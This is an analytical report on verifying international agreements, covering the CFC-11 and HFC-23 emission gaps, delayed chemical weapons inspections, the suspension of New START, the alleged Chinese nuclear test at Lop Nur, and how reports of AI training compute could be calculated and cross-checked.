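| What follows from a finding | Questions from the secretariat | A refused permit | Advice, aid or suspended rights | Evidence that others must act on |

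The row on consent matters most when a large state delays, because that state cannot stop a neighbouring country from measuring the air that blows across the border.

### What a sample of inspections can show

Suppose a state declares 100 sites, 5 of them are in breach, and inspectors can afford to visit 20, which they pick at random. The first site in breach has an 80 in 100 chance of being left out of the sample. If it is left out, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that the inspectors miss all five is

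(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so the chance that they visit at least one is about 68 per cent. They do this well with a fifth of the sites because they need to find only one of five. If a single site were in breach, their chance would be 20 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five, they would have to inspect 45 sites. They could also come back. If the same five sites stay in breach and the inspectors draw a new sample of 20 each year, the chance of visiting at least one within three years is about 97 per cent.

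These figures assume that an inspector who visits a site in breach will recognise the breach. If inspectors recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching the state in the first year falls from 68 per cent to about 41 per cent. The figures also assume that the state does not learn which sites have been chosen until it is too late to clean them up.

The calculation covers only sites that the state has declared. Inspectors draw their sample from the state's own list, so they cannot select a site that is missing from it. Visiting all 100 declared sites would reveal every breach at those sites, provided the inspectors recognised them, but would not reveal any hidden sites. A state that moved its five illegal operations to undeclared buildings would cut its yearly risk of detection from 68 per cent to zero, and the inspectors would report no breaches from their 20 visits.

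To find an undeclared site, inspectors need an outside lead, such as a satellite image, a tip-off or a purchase that no declared site can explain, and they need the state to let them in. Some illegal factories, however, release a gas that instruments abroad can detect.

### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008 and would leak it for decades, though the rate should have fallen over time.

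CFC-11 lasts an average of about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so without any emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7 per cent a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by 0.85 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about half of the gas that the atmosphere destroyed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline had since slowed to 0.4 per cent a year. This meant that either emissions had risen or the atmosphere was removing less of the gas.

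Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. Air mixes slowly between the two hemispheres, so a gas that comes mainly from northern factories is more concentrated in the north, and for CFC-11 this difference had grown by 50 per cent. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air samples with more CFC-11 also contained more of certain industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, but only after 2012. Wind models traced the polluted samples to eastern Asia.

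The team estimated that global emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year (about 25 per cent), plus or minus 5,000 tonnes. That range is one standard deviation either way, which normally leaves about a one in three chance that the true figure lies outside it. Unusual winds had also slowed the decline, so the real rise could have been as little as half the estimate. But winds alone could not explain the data, because the difference between the hemispheres did not grow when the team ran its models with constant emissions.

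Emissions from old products did not explain the rise well either. Demolition crews release CFC-11 when they break up old foam, but an increase from demolition should have begun in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, and US emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. To account for the rise, old products would have had to leak at twice the rate of 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, and published in May 2018, about five years after the rise began.

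### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The stations used for the global estimate are remote so that nearby factories do not distort their readings, but this also makes them poor at locating a source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used measurements from two stations much closer to the suspected region, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers did not need China's permission because both stations are in neighbouring countries.

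Such stations measure the air many times a day. Clean air provides a baseline, and air from an industrial region produces a spike above it. A weather model then calculates where the air had been over the previous days. If the spikes appear after the wind has crossed one Chinese province but not after it has crossed Korea, the source is probably in that province. In practice the researchers look for the map of emissions that best fits all the readings. The result depends partly on the model, so they compared four modelling systems.

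They attributed at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Later work using the same two stations estimated the region's emissions at about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2017, up from 7,200 (±1,500) in 2008–2012.

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called this the "first known substantive violation" of the protocol, although Russia had already breached it by missing a deadline. Russia had admitted that breach in advance, but nobody could have found the new CFC-11 in the figures that states reported.

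### China's response

By June 2018, within weeks of the first paper, the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had pointed to eight factories in China as suspects (UNEP, 2018). The agency's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* reports that more than 85 per cent of the foam companies it surveyed confirmed using CFC-11, though those companies may not be typical of the industry.

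Chinese inspectors found much less in an early round of checks on 19 foam makers and a business cluster, with one firm using CFC-11 and six investigations still open, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. They also identified two illegal producers, in Henan and Liaoning. Neither province was one of the two that Rigby and colleagues had singled out, but the measurements could still be right. Foam makers lose much more of the gas while using it than chemical plants lose while making it, so a map of emissions mostly shows where the gas is used.

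China Daily, a state newspaper, reported official totals of 73 cases of illegal production, use or sale of ozone-depleting substances between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen involved CFC-11, and the authorities seized 84 tonnes of it, less than 1 per cent of the estimated rise in global CFC-11 emissions for a single year. Seizures always understate production because inspectors can seize only what is on the premises when they arrive, but these cases still cannot account for most of the gas.

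According to Caixin Global's *China Denies Role in Increased Emissions of Banned Ozone-Depleting Gas* (2019), the environment ministry disputed the study, saying that neither national inspections nor domestic data supported the findings. The ministry also stepped up enforcement. According to a document that UNEP circulated to the parties in 2019, 370 local officers had been trained in inspection and the use of portable detectors, and ten chemical companies had set up a hotline and reward fund for informers. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases* reports that one company was fined 700,000 yuan and had to hand over 1.4 million yuan in profits.

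Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (± 6,000) from 2018 to 2019, returning to about their level before the rise. They attributed 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the decline since 2014–2017 to eastern China. The pandemic cannot have caused the fall, which came before 2020.

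Montzka and colleagues think that stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the fall in CFC-11 emissions, though it may not have been the only cause. After 2013, eastern China had emitted more than expected of both carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which plants make alongside CFC-11. Emissions of these two gases fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. Illegal production was therefore probably declining in 2017 and 2018, and some of that decline may have begun before anyone published the evidence. In January 2018, four months before the first paper, the ministry issued a document stressing strict controls. The measurements show that production fell, but not how much of the fall was due to their publication.

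### A gap that has lasted since 2015

The parties have made less progress with HFC-23. Factories produce this gas as a by-product when they make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but factories can capture and burn the gas.

Until 2014, rich countries paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23 under a UN scheme that verified how much they destroyed. China and India then adopted their own programmes. China reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015 and 98 per cent in 2017, and India ordered its producers to burn all their HFC-23 from October 2016.

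Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* that global HFC-23 emissions should have fallen by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, to about 2,400 tonnes a year. Readings from five remote stations showed that emissions instead reached a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018, give or take 900 tonnes.

The team thought it likely that the reported cuts had not fully happened, though it could not rule out secret production of HCFC-22. If China's cuts were real, emissions from developed countries would have had to rise by 780 per cent between 2015 and 2017, or India's by 690 per cent, to produce the measured total. A fault in the method is unlikely, because measured emissions had stayed close to expected ones for the 20 years up to 2014, including the years when the UN scheme was checking the factories. The two diverged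 after those checks and payments stopped.

Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment has required its parties to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable". The requirement has applied to China since 15 September 2021, and China banned direct emissions from the same day, according to the environmental policy institute IGSD (2024). In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) examined whether other sources, such as the manufacture of other chemicals or reactions in the atmosphere, could explain the gap between reported and actual emissions. All reported emissions plus the highest published estimates for these sources came to only 4,600 of the 15,500 tonnes emitted in 2021.

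The most recent figures, for 2023, come from Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*:

| Area | Measured HFC-23 emissions in 2023, tonnes | Difference from reported emissions, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 11,400 to 12,800 more |
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 4,700 ± 700 more than all of China reported |
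| South Korea, North Korea and western Japan | About 340 | About 300 more |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 130 ± 40 more than reported for 2022 |
| Australia | 25 | 30 less |
| India, Russia and the United States | No estimate | Unknown |

China reported generating 19,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023 and emitting 900, which would mean its factories kept 95 per cent out of the air. Measurements over eastern China showed emissions of 5,600 tonnes. If these came from the same process, the factories kept out at most about 71 per cent. Western Europe's figures are much smaller, but its measured emissions were also several times what its governments reported.

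Global emissions have fallen by 16 per cent from their peak in 2018–2019. Emissions from eastern China have also fallen, from about 8,000 tonnes, but are still about six times what China reports for the whole country.

### What the measurements could not show

Air measurements could locate the CFC-11 emissions to within a province or two, but could not identify a company. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, which announced the work of Rigby and colleagues, the study could not even determine which industry was responsible. Investigators identified the foam makers by talking to them.

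The measurements also could not show whether the Chinese government knew about the illegal production, because a hidden workshop releases the same gas as a factory that officials protect. China's case records show that the authorities knew of some illegal production before 2018, but they could have known of a dozen small cases without knowing that there were many more. A party is responsible for its national total whether or not its government knew. The government's knowledge matters more for choosing a response. If it was deceived, it needs better inspectors, but if it ignored the illegal production, it needs a reason to enforce the rules.

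Even the amount of CFC-11 produced is uncertain, because most of it stays in the foam for years. Extra emissions of 10,000 tonnes imply 40,000 tonnes of production if a quarter of the gas escapes while companies make and use it, but only 20,000 if half does. Allowing for this uncertainty, Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. By 2020 this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam worldwide, which will keep leaking after the factories have closed.

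The largest gap in technical verification is geographical, because monitoring stations do not cover every region. Rigby and colleagues attributed part of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, but nobody has located the source of the rest. For HFC-23, regional measurements accounted for only 43 per cent of global emissions in 2023. India reported no HFC-23 emissions in 2021 and 2022, although it has several HCFC-22 factories. Russia reported about as much as China in 2021, despite having a much smaller industry. Both countries' reports may be accurate, but Adam and colleagues point out that no station is placed to check them.

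Comparing large states by the size of the proven gap is unfair because the result depends partly on where the stations are. China looks worse than India or Russia partly because South Korea has a good station downwind of Chinese factories.

### Why the parties still had to negotiate

The measurements did not settle whether China had broken the protocol. For CFC-11, the protocol limits production and consumption, but the stations measure emissions, so somebody had to judge whether old foam could explain the difference. For HFC-23, somebody has to decide what "to the extent practicable" means. Projects supported by the protocol's fund must keep emissions to 0.1 per cent of the weight of the product. In 2023, global HFC-23 emissions were about 1.1 per cent of reported HCFC-22 production. Measurements cannot settle whether a factory owner would be right to argue that 0.1 per cent is practicable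 only for plants that receive the fund's money.

The accused state also needs a chance to reply, and its reply may be right. Zambia's apparent breach turned out to be double counting. China's ministry was entitled to present its inspection results, though a count of closed workshops is weak evidence against consistent measurements from several stations.

Foreign scientists could not enter a factory in Shandong or prosecute its owner, so only the Chinese authorities could stop the illegal production. UNEP kept up a dialogue with China throughout 2018. That November the parties met in Quito and adopted a decision on how to investigate and address the emissions, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Montreal Protocol takes steps to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs*. The air measurements also let the other parties check whether China's campaign was working without relying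 on China's own account.

It is less clear why the same approach has not closed the HFC-23 gap. One likely reason is that the CFC-11 makers were already breaking Chinese law, so the government could close them down and take the credit. The HFC-23 appears to come from licensed factories, and the government itself has reported near-total cuts in their emissions. Accepting the measurements would mean admitting that those reports were wrong. So far, the parties have asked their scientists for one report in 2023 and an update in 2024. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* calls how the countries will respond "a fraught question".

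Better data could narrow the disagreement. Parties already have to report HFC-23 emissions for each factory, so a panel could ask which plants account for the difference, and a meter on each plant's exhaust would show it directly. Ray Weiss, one of the scientists who run the network of monitoring stations, said in a University of Bristol statement that the parties began to extend it after the CFC-11 case. China now has its own stations. In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 6,814 new measurements to show that the country's emissions of CFC-12, another banned gas, have kept falling. Stations inside a country can locate a source much more precisely than stations abroad, but the government can close them or withhold the readings. To check India's and Russia's reports from outside, scientists would need a neighbour downwind of the factories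 that is willing to host a station.

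## What remains of verification when a large state withholds consent?

Scientists in South Korea and Japan could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission, but inspectors cannot enter a factory or a missile base unless the state that controls it lets them in. Other countries lost different evidence in each of three cases. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention but took almost three years to open its chemical industry to inspectors. Russia suspended a nuclear arms treaty it had carried out for years. The United States and China signed the nuclear test ban but never ratified it.

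### The United States keeps chemical inspectors waiting

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, requires its parties to declare the civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, inspects these plants. The United States ratified the convention in 1997 but missed the July deadline for the first declarations because it had no law requiring private companies to take part.

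The United States lacked an implementing law, which was no legal excuse but was a real obstacle. In October 1998 Congress passed an act that, according to the Federal Register (1999), authorised the government to require companies to submit declarations and admit inspectors. In June 1999 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to write the detailed rules that companies still needed, and the department issued them on 30 December. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* attributes the delay to disputes between US agencies and does not suggest that the plants had anything to hide.

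Until the United States declared its industrial chemical plants, the OPCW could not inspect them, because it chooses sites from each party's declarations. Meanwhile, it carried out more than 300 inspections at industrial sites in other countries, including some owned by American companies.

The delay also burdened countries that had met the deadline. When it became clear that the inspections scheduled in the United States for 1999 would not happen, the OPCW moved some of them to other countries. The governments there resented that their companies faced more inspections than American companies did. The Arms Control Association reports no penalty for the United States, and it is unclear whether the complaints sped up the rules.

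Even under the new rules, the United States planned to limit OPCW inspections. It expected to declare its plants for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, and Schedule 2 chemicals by the end of April 2000, and to receive the first inspectors in May. But the Commerce Department, which said it was short of money and staff, planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted. It would accept only one team at a time and would not support two industry inspections within a week of each other.

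If each visit lasted four days, with a week between visits, the inspectors could start one every eleven days, or about 33 a year. The 18 American sites planned for inspection in 2000 would have fitted within that limit. But the limit let the United States control the pace of inspections, and the inspectors could not make up for lost time by sending more teams. A state that has legally accepted inspections can still limit their number through its provision of escorts and its scheduling.

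### Russia suspends New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and also limited the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. The two governments regularly exchanged data on their forces and notified each other of changes. Each also had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia's suspension of new START treaty "invalid"*.

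Both also used national technical means, the arms-treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection, which need no help from the state being watched. Analysts can count large objects such as missile silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but they cannot see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. If they count 100 missiles that can each carry between one and four warheads, the total could be anything from 100 to 400. The state being watched might declare 180 in the data exchange. When inspectors came to a missile base, its officers told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads.

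Inspections had stopped before Russia suspended New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the United States complained in early 2023 that Russia had misused a provision exempting some sites from inspection and had failed to reschedule a meeting of the treaty's two-party commission within 45 days.

Without inspections, the United States could judge the danger from Russia's arsenal better than it could judge Russia's compliance. In its last figures, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one fewer than the limit. The US government thought that Russia was probably within the limit at the end of the year but, as the Arms Control Association reported, it could not determine whether Russia had stayed there throughout 2022. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the government added that any earlier excess was not militarily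 significant. Satellites could have revealed a large expansion of Russia's missile force, but they could not confirm a margin of one warhead.

President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, he would bring Russia back only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and the United Kingdom joined arms control talks. No clause in the treaty allowed a suspension. Russia's ambassador in Washington had said his country would keep exchanging notifications and data, but the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* reports that Russia had stopped both by late March. Russia continued to give notice of ballistic missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires.

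The Pentagon said several times after the announcement that it saw no change in the posture of Russia's nuclear forces, a conclusion it could reach without Russian cooperation. But even satellite monitoring had depended partly on the treaty, because Article X barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding its forces from them.

The United States responded by withholding much of the same information from Russia:

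- It stopped sending Russia its detailed data on its forces.
- It stopped its notifications, except those of missile launches under the 1988 agreement.
- It suspended inspections on its own territory.
- It stopped sharing telemetry, the technical signals that a missile transmits during a test flight.

The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) defended these steps as lawful countermeasures. In the US view, Russia's suspension of the treaty was invalid, so Russia was still bound by the treaty and was violating it. The department told Russia about the steps in advance and, according to Meduza (2023), offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance.

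The United States published its own totals in May 2023 and marked Russia's as not provided. Other countries therefore lost access to current Russian totals, the only Russian data they had ever seen, because the treaty did not allow the United States to publish Russia's detailed data.

The United States lost little by taking these countermeasures, since Russia had already stopped sending it data. But they gave Russia little reason to return to the treaty, because Russia had demanded a change in American policy on Ukraine, which mattered far more to both governments than a list of missile bases. Withholding information in return may discourage a state from suspending a treaty, but it did not bring Russia back.

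New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But *Садитесь, тройка!*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that Russia and the United States were left with no treaty limits, informal understandings or negotiations on new limits. If the handshake deal existed, it would have run out in August. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own. A few Cold War agreements remain in force, but they aim to prevent misunderstandings, not limit weapons.

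The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no limits or inspections. China has little reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. However, Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. For now, American satellites can still show what Russia builds, but there is no agreed limit to compare it with.

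### Sensors for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states named in it have ratified, and nine of them had not, including the United States and China.

The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, did not wait for them to build its sensor network. It had certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities by early 2026, in countries that agreed to host them. They use four methods:

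- Seismic stations record waves that travel through the ground.
- Hydroacoustic stations listen for sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations record very low sound in the air, which people cannot hear.
- Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material that an explosion may release.

Seismic stations matter most for underground tests. Analysts locate an event by comparing when its waves reached different stations, then use the types of wave to judge its cause. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and sends out strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground as they pass. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, usually producing stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. If the signal is weak or only one station records it, both the location and the cause are uncertain.

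The network can identify explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six tests that North Korea declared. Analysts may be able to detect much smaller ones at former test sites, because they can compare a new signal with those of past explosions in the same rock. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) cites an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that such comparisons could reveal a blast of a few tonnes.

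### The 2020 tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Until then the United States had only expressed concerns about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026), and he ruled out an earthquake or a mining blast (Deccan Chronicle, *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*).

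China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and an attempt to find a pretext for new American tests. In an interview the ministry published, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, relied on the CTBTO's first statement (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2026).

In that statement, CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. But the network cannot reliably identify explosions below 500 tonnes, so this was only weak evidence that no small test took place. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) described two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart and far below the 500-tonne level, and said that these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Yeaw had described one explosion, while the CTBTO placed the two events about 60 kilometres apart, though locations estimated from such weak signals are imprecise.

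NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that looks for nuclear tests, examined the signal. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion, but warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it. It could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

DiNanno attributed the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. Liang takes figures for this effect from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. In hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, the factor would be 20 to 40, so an explosion of 300 tonnes could look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. That is generally far too small for the network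 to identify, but it might be large enough to compare with old signals from the same site. A state planning such a test would also struggle to predict how much the cavity would weaken the signal.

The American account is physically possible, but the public evidence does not establish it. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted in mid-February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim. Both governments also have something to gain from their accounts. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he accused China. China would have strong reason to deny a test even if it had conducted one.

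Satellite images of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, show new drilling and buildings, but not what happens in the tunnels. The United States also works in tunnels at its old test site, where it blows up small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not forbid this. Similar work at Lop Nur could explain the drilling and buildings, so the images alone cannot show whether China is conducting banned tests.

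An on-site inspection near the event might have produced better evidence. The treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force, and even then at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve each one. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so both have helped to prevent an inspection at Lop Nur that could test the US accusation.

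American and Chinese officials have pursued the matter outside the treaty, discussing the allegation quietly in 2026 on the margins of international meetings. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground. The official purpose was to improve detection of small nuclear blasts, according to the Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of hidden test that the United States accuses China of conducting. Better reference data could help analysts interpret future suspicious signals, and perhaps the earlier one.

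### Which tools need consent?

| Tool | Whose cooperation it needs | What happened when a large state held back |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations, data exchanges and notifications | The reporting state's | US industry declarations came almost three years late, and Russia stopped its data in 2023 |
| Routine inspections | The host state's, at every visit | The OPCW inspected other countries instead, and nobody could count Russia's warheads |
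| On-site inspections under the test ban | That of every state whose ratification the treaty requires, then the host's | Unavailable at Lop Nur |
| Sensors abroad | The country that hosts the sensor | A station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 events |
| Satellites and other national technical means | Nobody's, although hiding things makes them less useful | The United States could still watch Russia's forces |

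Monitoring tools that don't need the watched state's consent work best for large, visible changes. They can show a new missile field or a large explosion. It usually takes an on-site inspection to determine whether a missile carries two warheads or three, or whether a bomb caused a small tremor.

It also matters who owns the monitoring equipment. Few countries have good spy satellites, and the others must take the owner's word for what the images show. The test ban network belongs to an international organisation, so the United States could not be the only judge of the signal recorded in Kazakhstan. China could quote the organisation's findings, and other countries could see for themselves how little the data proved.

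### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention should deal with a party that refuses consent. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not. A state agrees to these inspections when it joins, so it has no right to refuse one later. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, whereas the test ban treaty requires a vote in favour of an inspection.

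The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, which negotiators intended to make cheating risky at the undeclared sites that routine inspections miss. But no party has requested one since the convention entered into force in 1997.

Several parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had reasons to request a challenge inspection. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but never requested an inspection. In April 2018, a chemical attack on Douma in Syria killed about 43 people. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, which is separate from a challenge inspection. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described a challenge inspection request as "uncharted territory".

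Governments have quieter options than requesting an inspection. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, described private consultations with other parties and "several visits" that Americans had made at their invitation. He insisted that a state did not have to try these options before requesting an inspection. A government that accepts a visit can correct a mistake without being publicly accused. But these visits also require consent, so they are least useful against a state determined to hide something.

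A challenge inspection is also risky for the state that requests it. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Someone could move a small stock of chemicals in that time. The accused state may also limit what the inspectors see to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If they find nothing, it will claim that they have cleared it, even if the suspicion was correct. To direct inspectors to the right building, the accuser may also have to reveal a spy or an intercepted message.

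Nobody knows how well the inspectors would do in practice. In 2002, 28 experts from eight countries held a workshop in Washington to work out what might go wrong. A poor first attempt could damage the procedure, which gives cautious governments another reason to wait.

The procedure is even harder to use against a large state. That state can respond by requesting an inspection of its accuser, which may have military laboratories that it does not want foreigners to enter. If inspectors find a weapon, the accused state may be able to veto any response by the UN Security Council. The threat alone may deter cheating by states that expect an inspection, but after almost three decades without a request, a large state has little reason to expect one.

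## What can reports of AI computing power show?

No treaty lets inspectors into data centres to count AI chips, the processors (such as Nvidia's H100) that companies use to train and run AI models. A government that wants to know how much computing power is in its own territory mostly has to ask the companies that own it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why computing power is still easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips are physical objects, large AI projects need huge numbers of them, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

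### Who knows what

| What a company could report | Who else may have a record | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | The chip maker, and customs offices if the chips crossed a border | What the chips are doing |
| Data centres and their power supply | The electricity company and planning officials, and satellites can find large sites | Which machines use the electricity |
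| Customers who rent computing power | The customers' banks, and sometimes nobody | Whom the customer is working for |
| Large training runs | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips | What the finished model can do |

An AI developer knows more than anyone else about its training run, and can estimate the computing power it will use before the run starts. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, a developer has only a rough idea of the model's size three to twelve months before training. In the last two weeks before training, it has committed the chips and can estimate the total with confidence. A government could therefore learn of a large model before the run starts, and the run usually takes two to six months. Montreal Protocol reports, by contrast, cover only gas that factories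 have already made.

The bills of cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are a second record. They show which customers had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, and for how long. They give only an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done on those chips, because the customer may have spent part of the time running finished models. A developer can also split its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole run. If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group, the bills are not an independent record.

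Some data centre operators know even less. A colocation operator provides the building, power and cooling, but its customers bring their own chips, so the operator may not know who ultimately uses those chips.

### Calculating a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with fractions. For a run on identical chips, the formula is

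training compute = chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × seconds

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Erben and colleagues put the share of speed used in training language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Suppose a company uses 10,000 of these chips at 40 per cent for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

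10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about three times 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. The formula multiplies its four inputs, so halving any one of them halves the result.

| What the company reports | Result, FLOP |
|---|---|
| The true figures | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 per cent of speed used instead of 40 | 4.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 20 per cent of speed used instead of 40 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
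| 5,000 chips instead of 10,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3,000 chips instead of 10,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 6,000 chips, 25 per cent and 75 days | 0.96 × 10²⁵ |

To get under the threshold by changing one number, the company would have to hide more than two-thirds of its chips or claim to have used only 13 per cent of their speed. Either might attract attention. The understatement in the last row is harder to catch because it is spread over three inputs, each of which looks plausible on its own.

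A company can also understate its total by using the speed for the wrong number format. Chips can perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a company that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the 16-bit speed reports about half the operations it performed.

A regulator can check the result with a different formula, which uses the model instead of the hardware:

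training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to correct it. A model with 340 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If its developer used the hardware formula and reported 0.96 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported figure would be about a third of that estimate.

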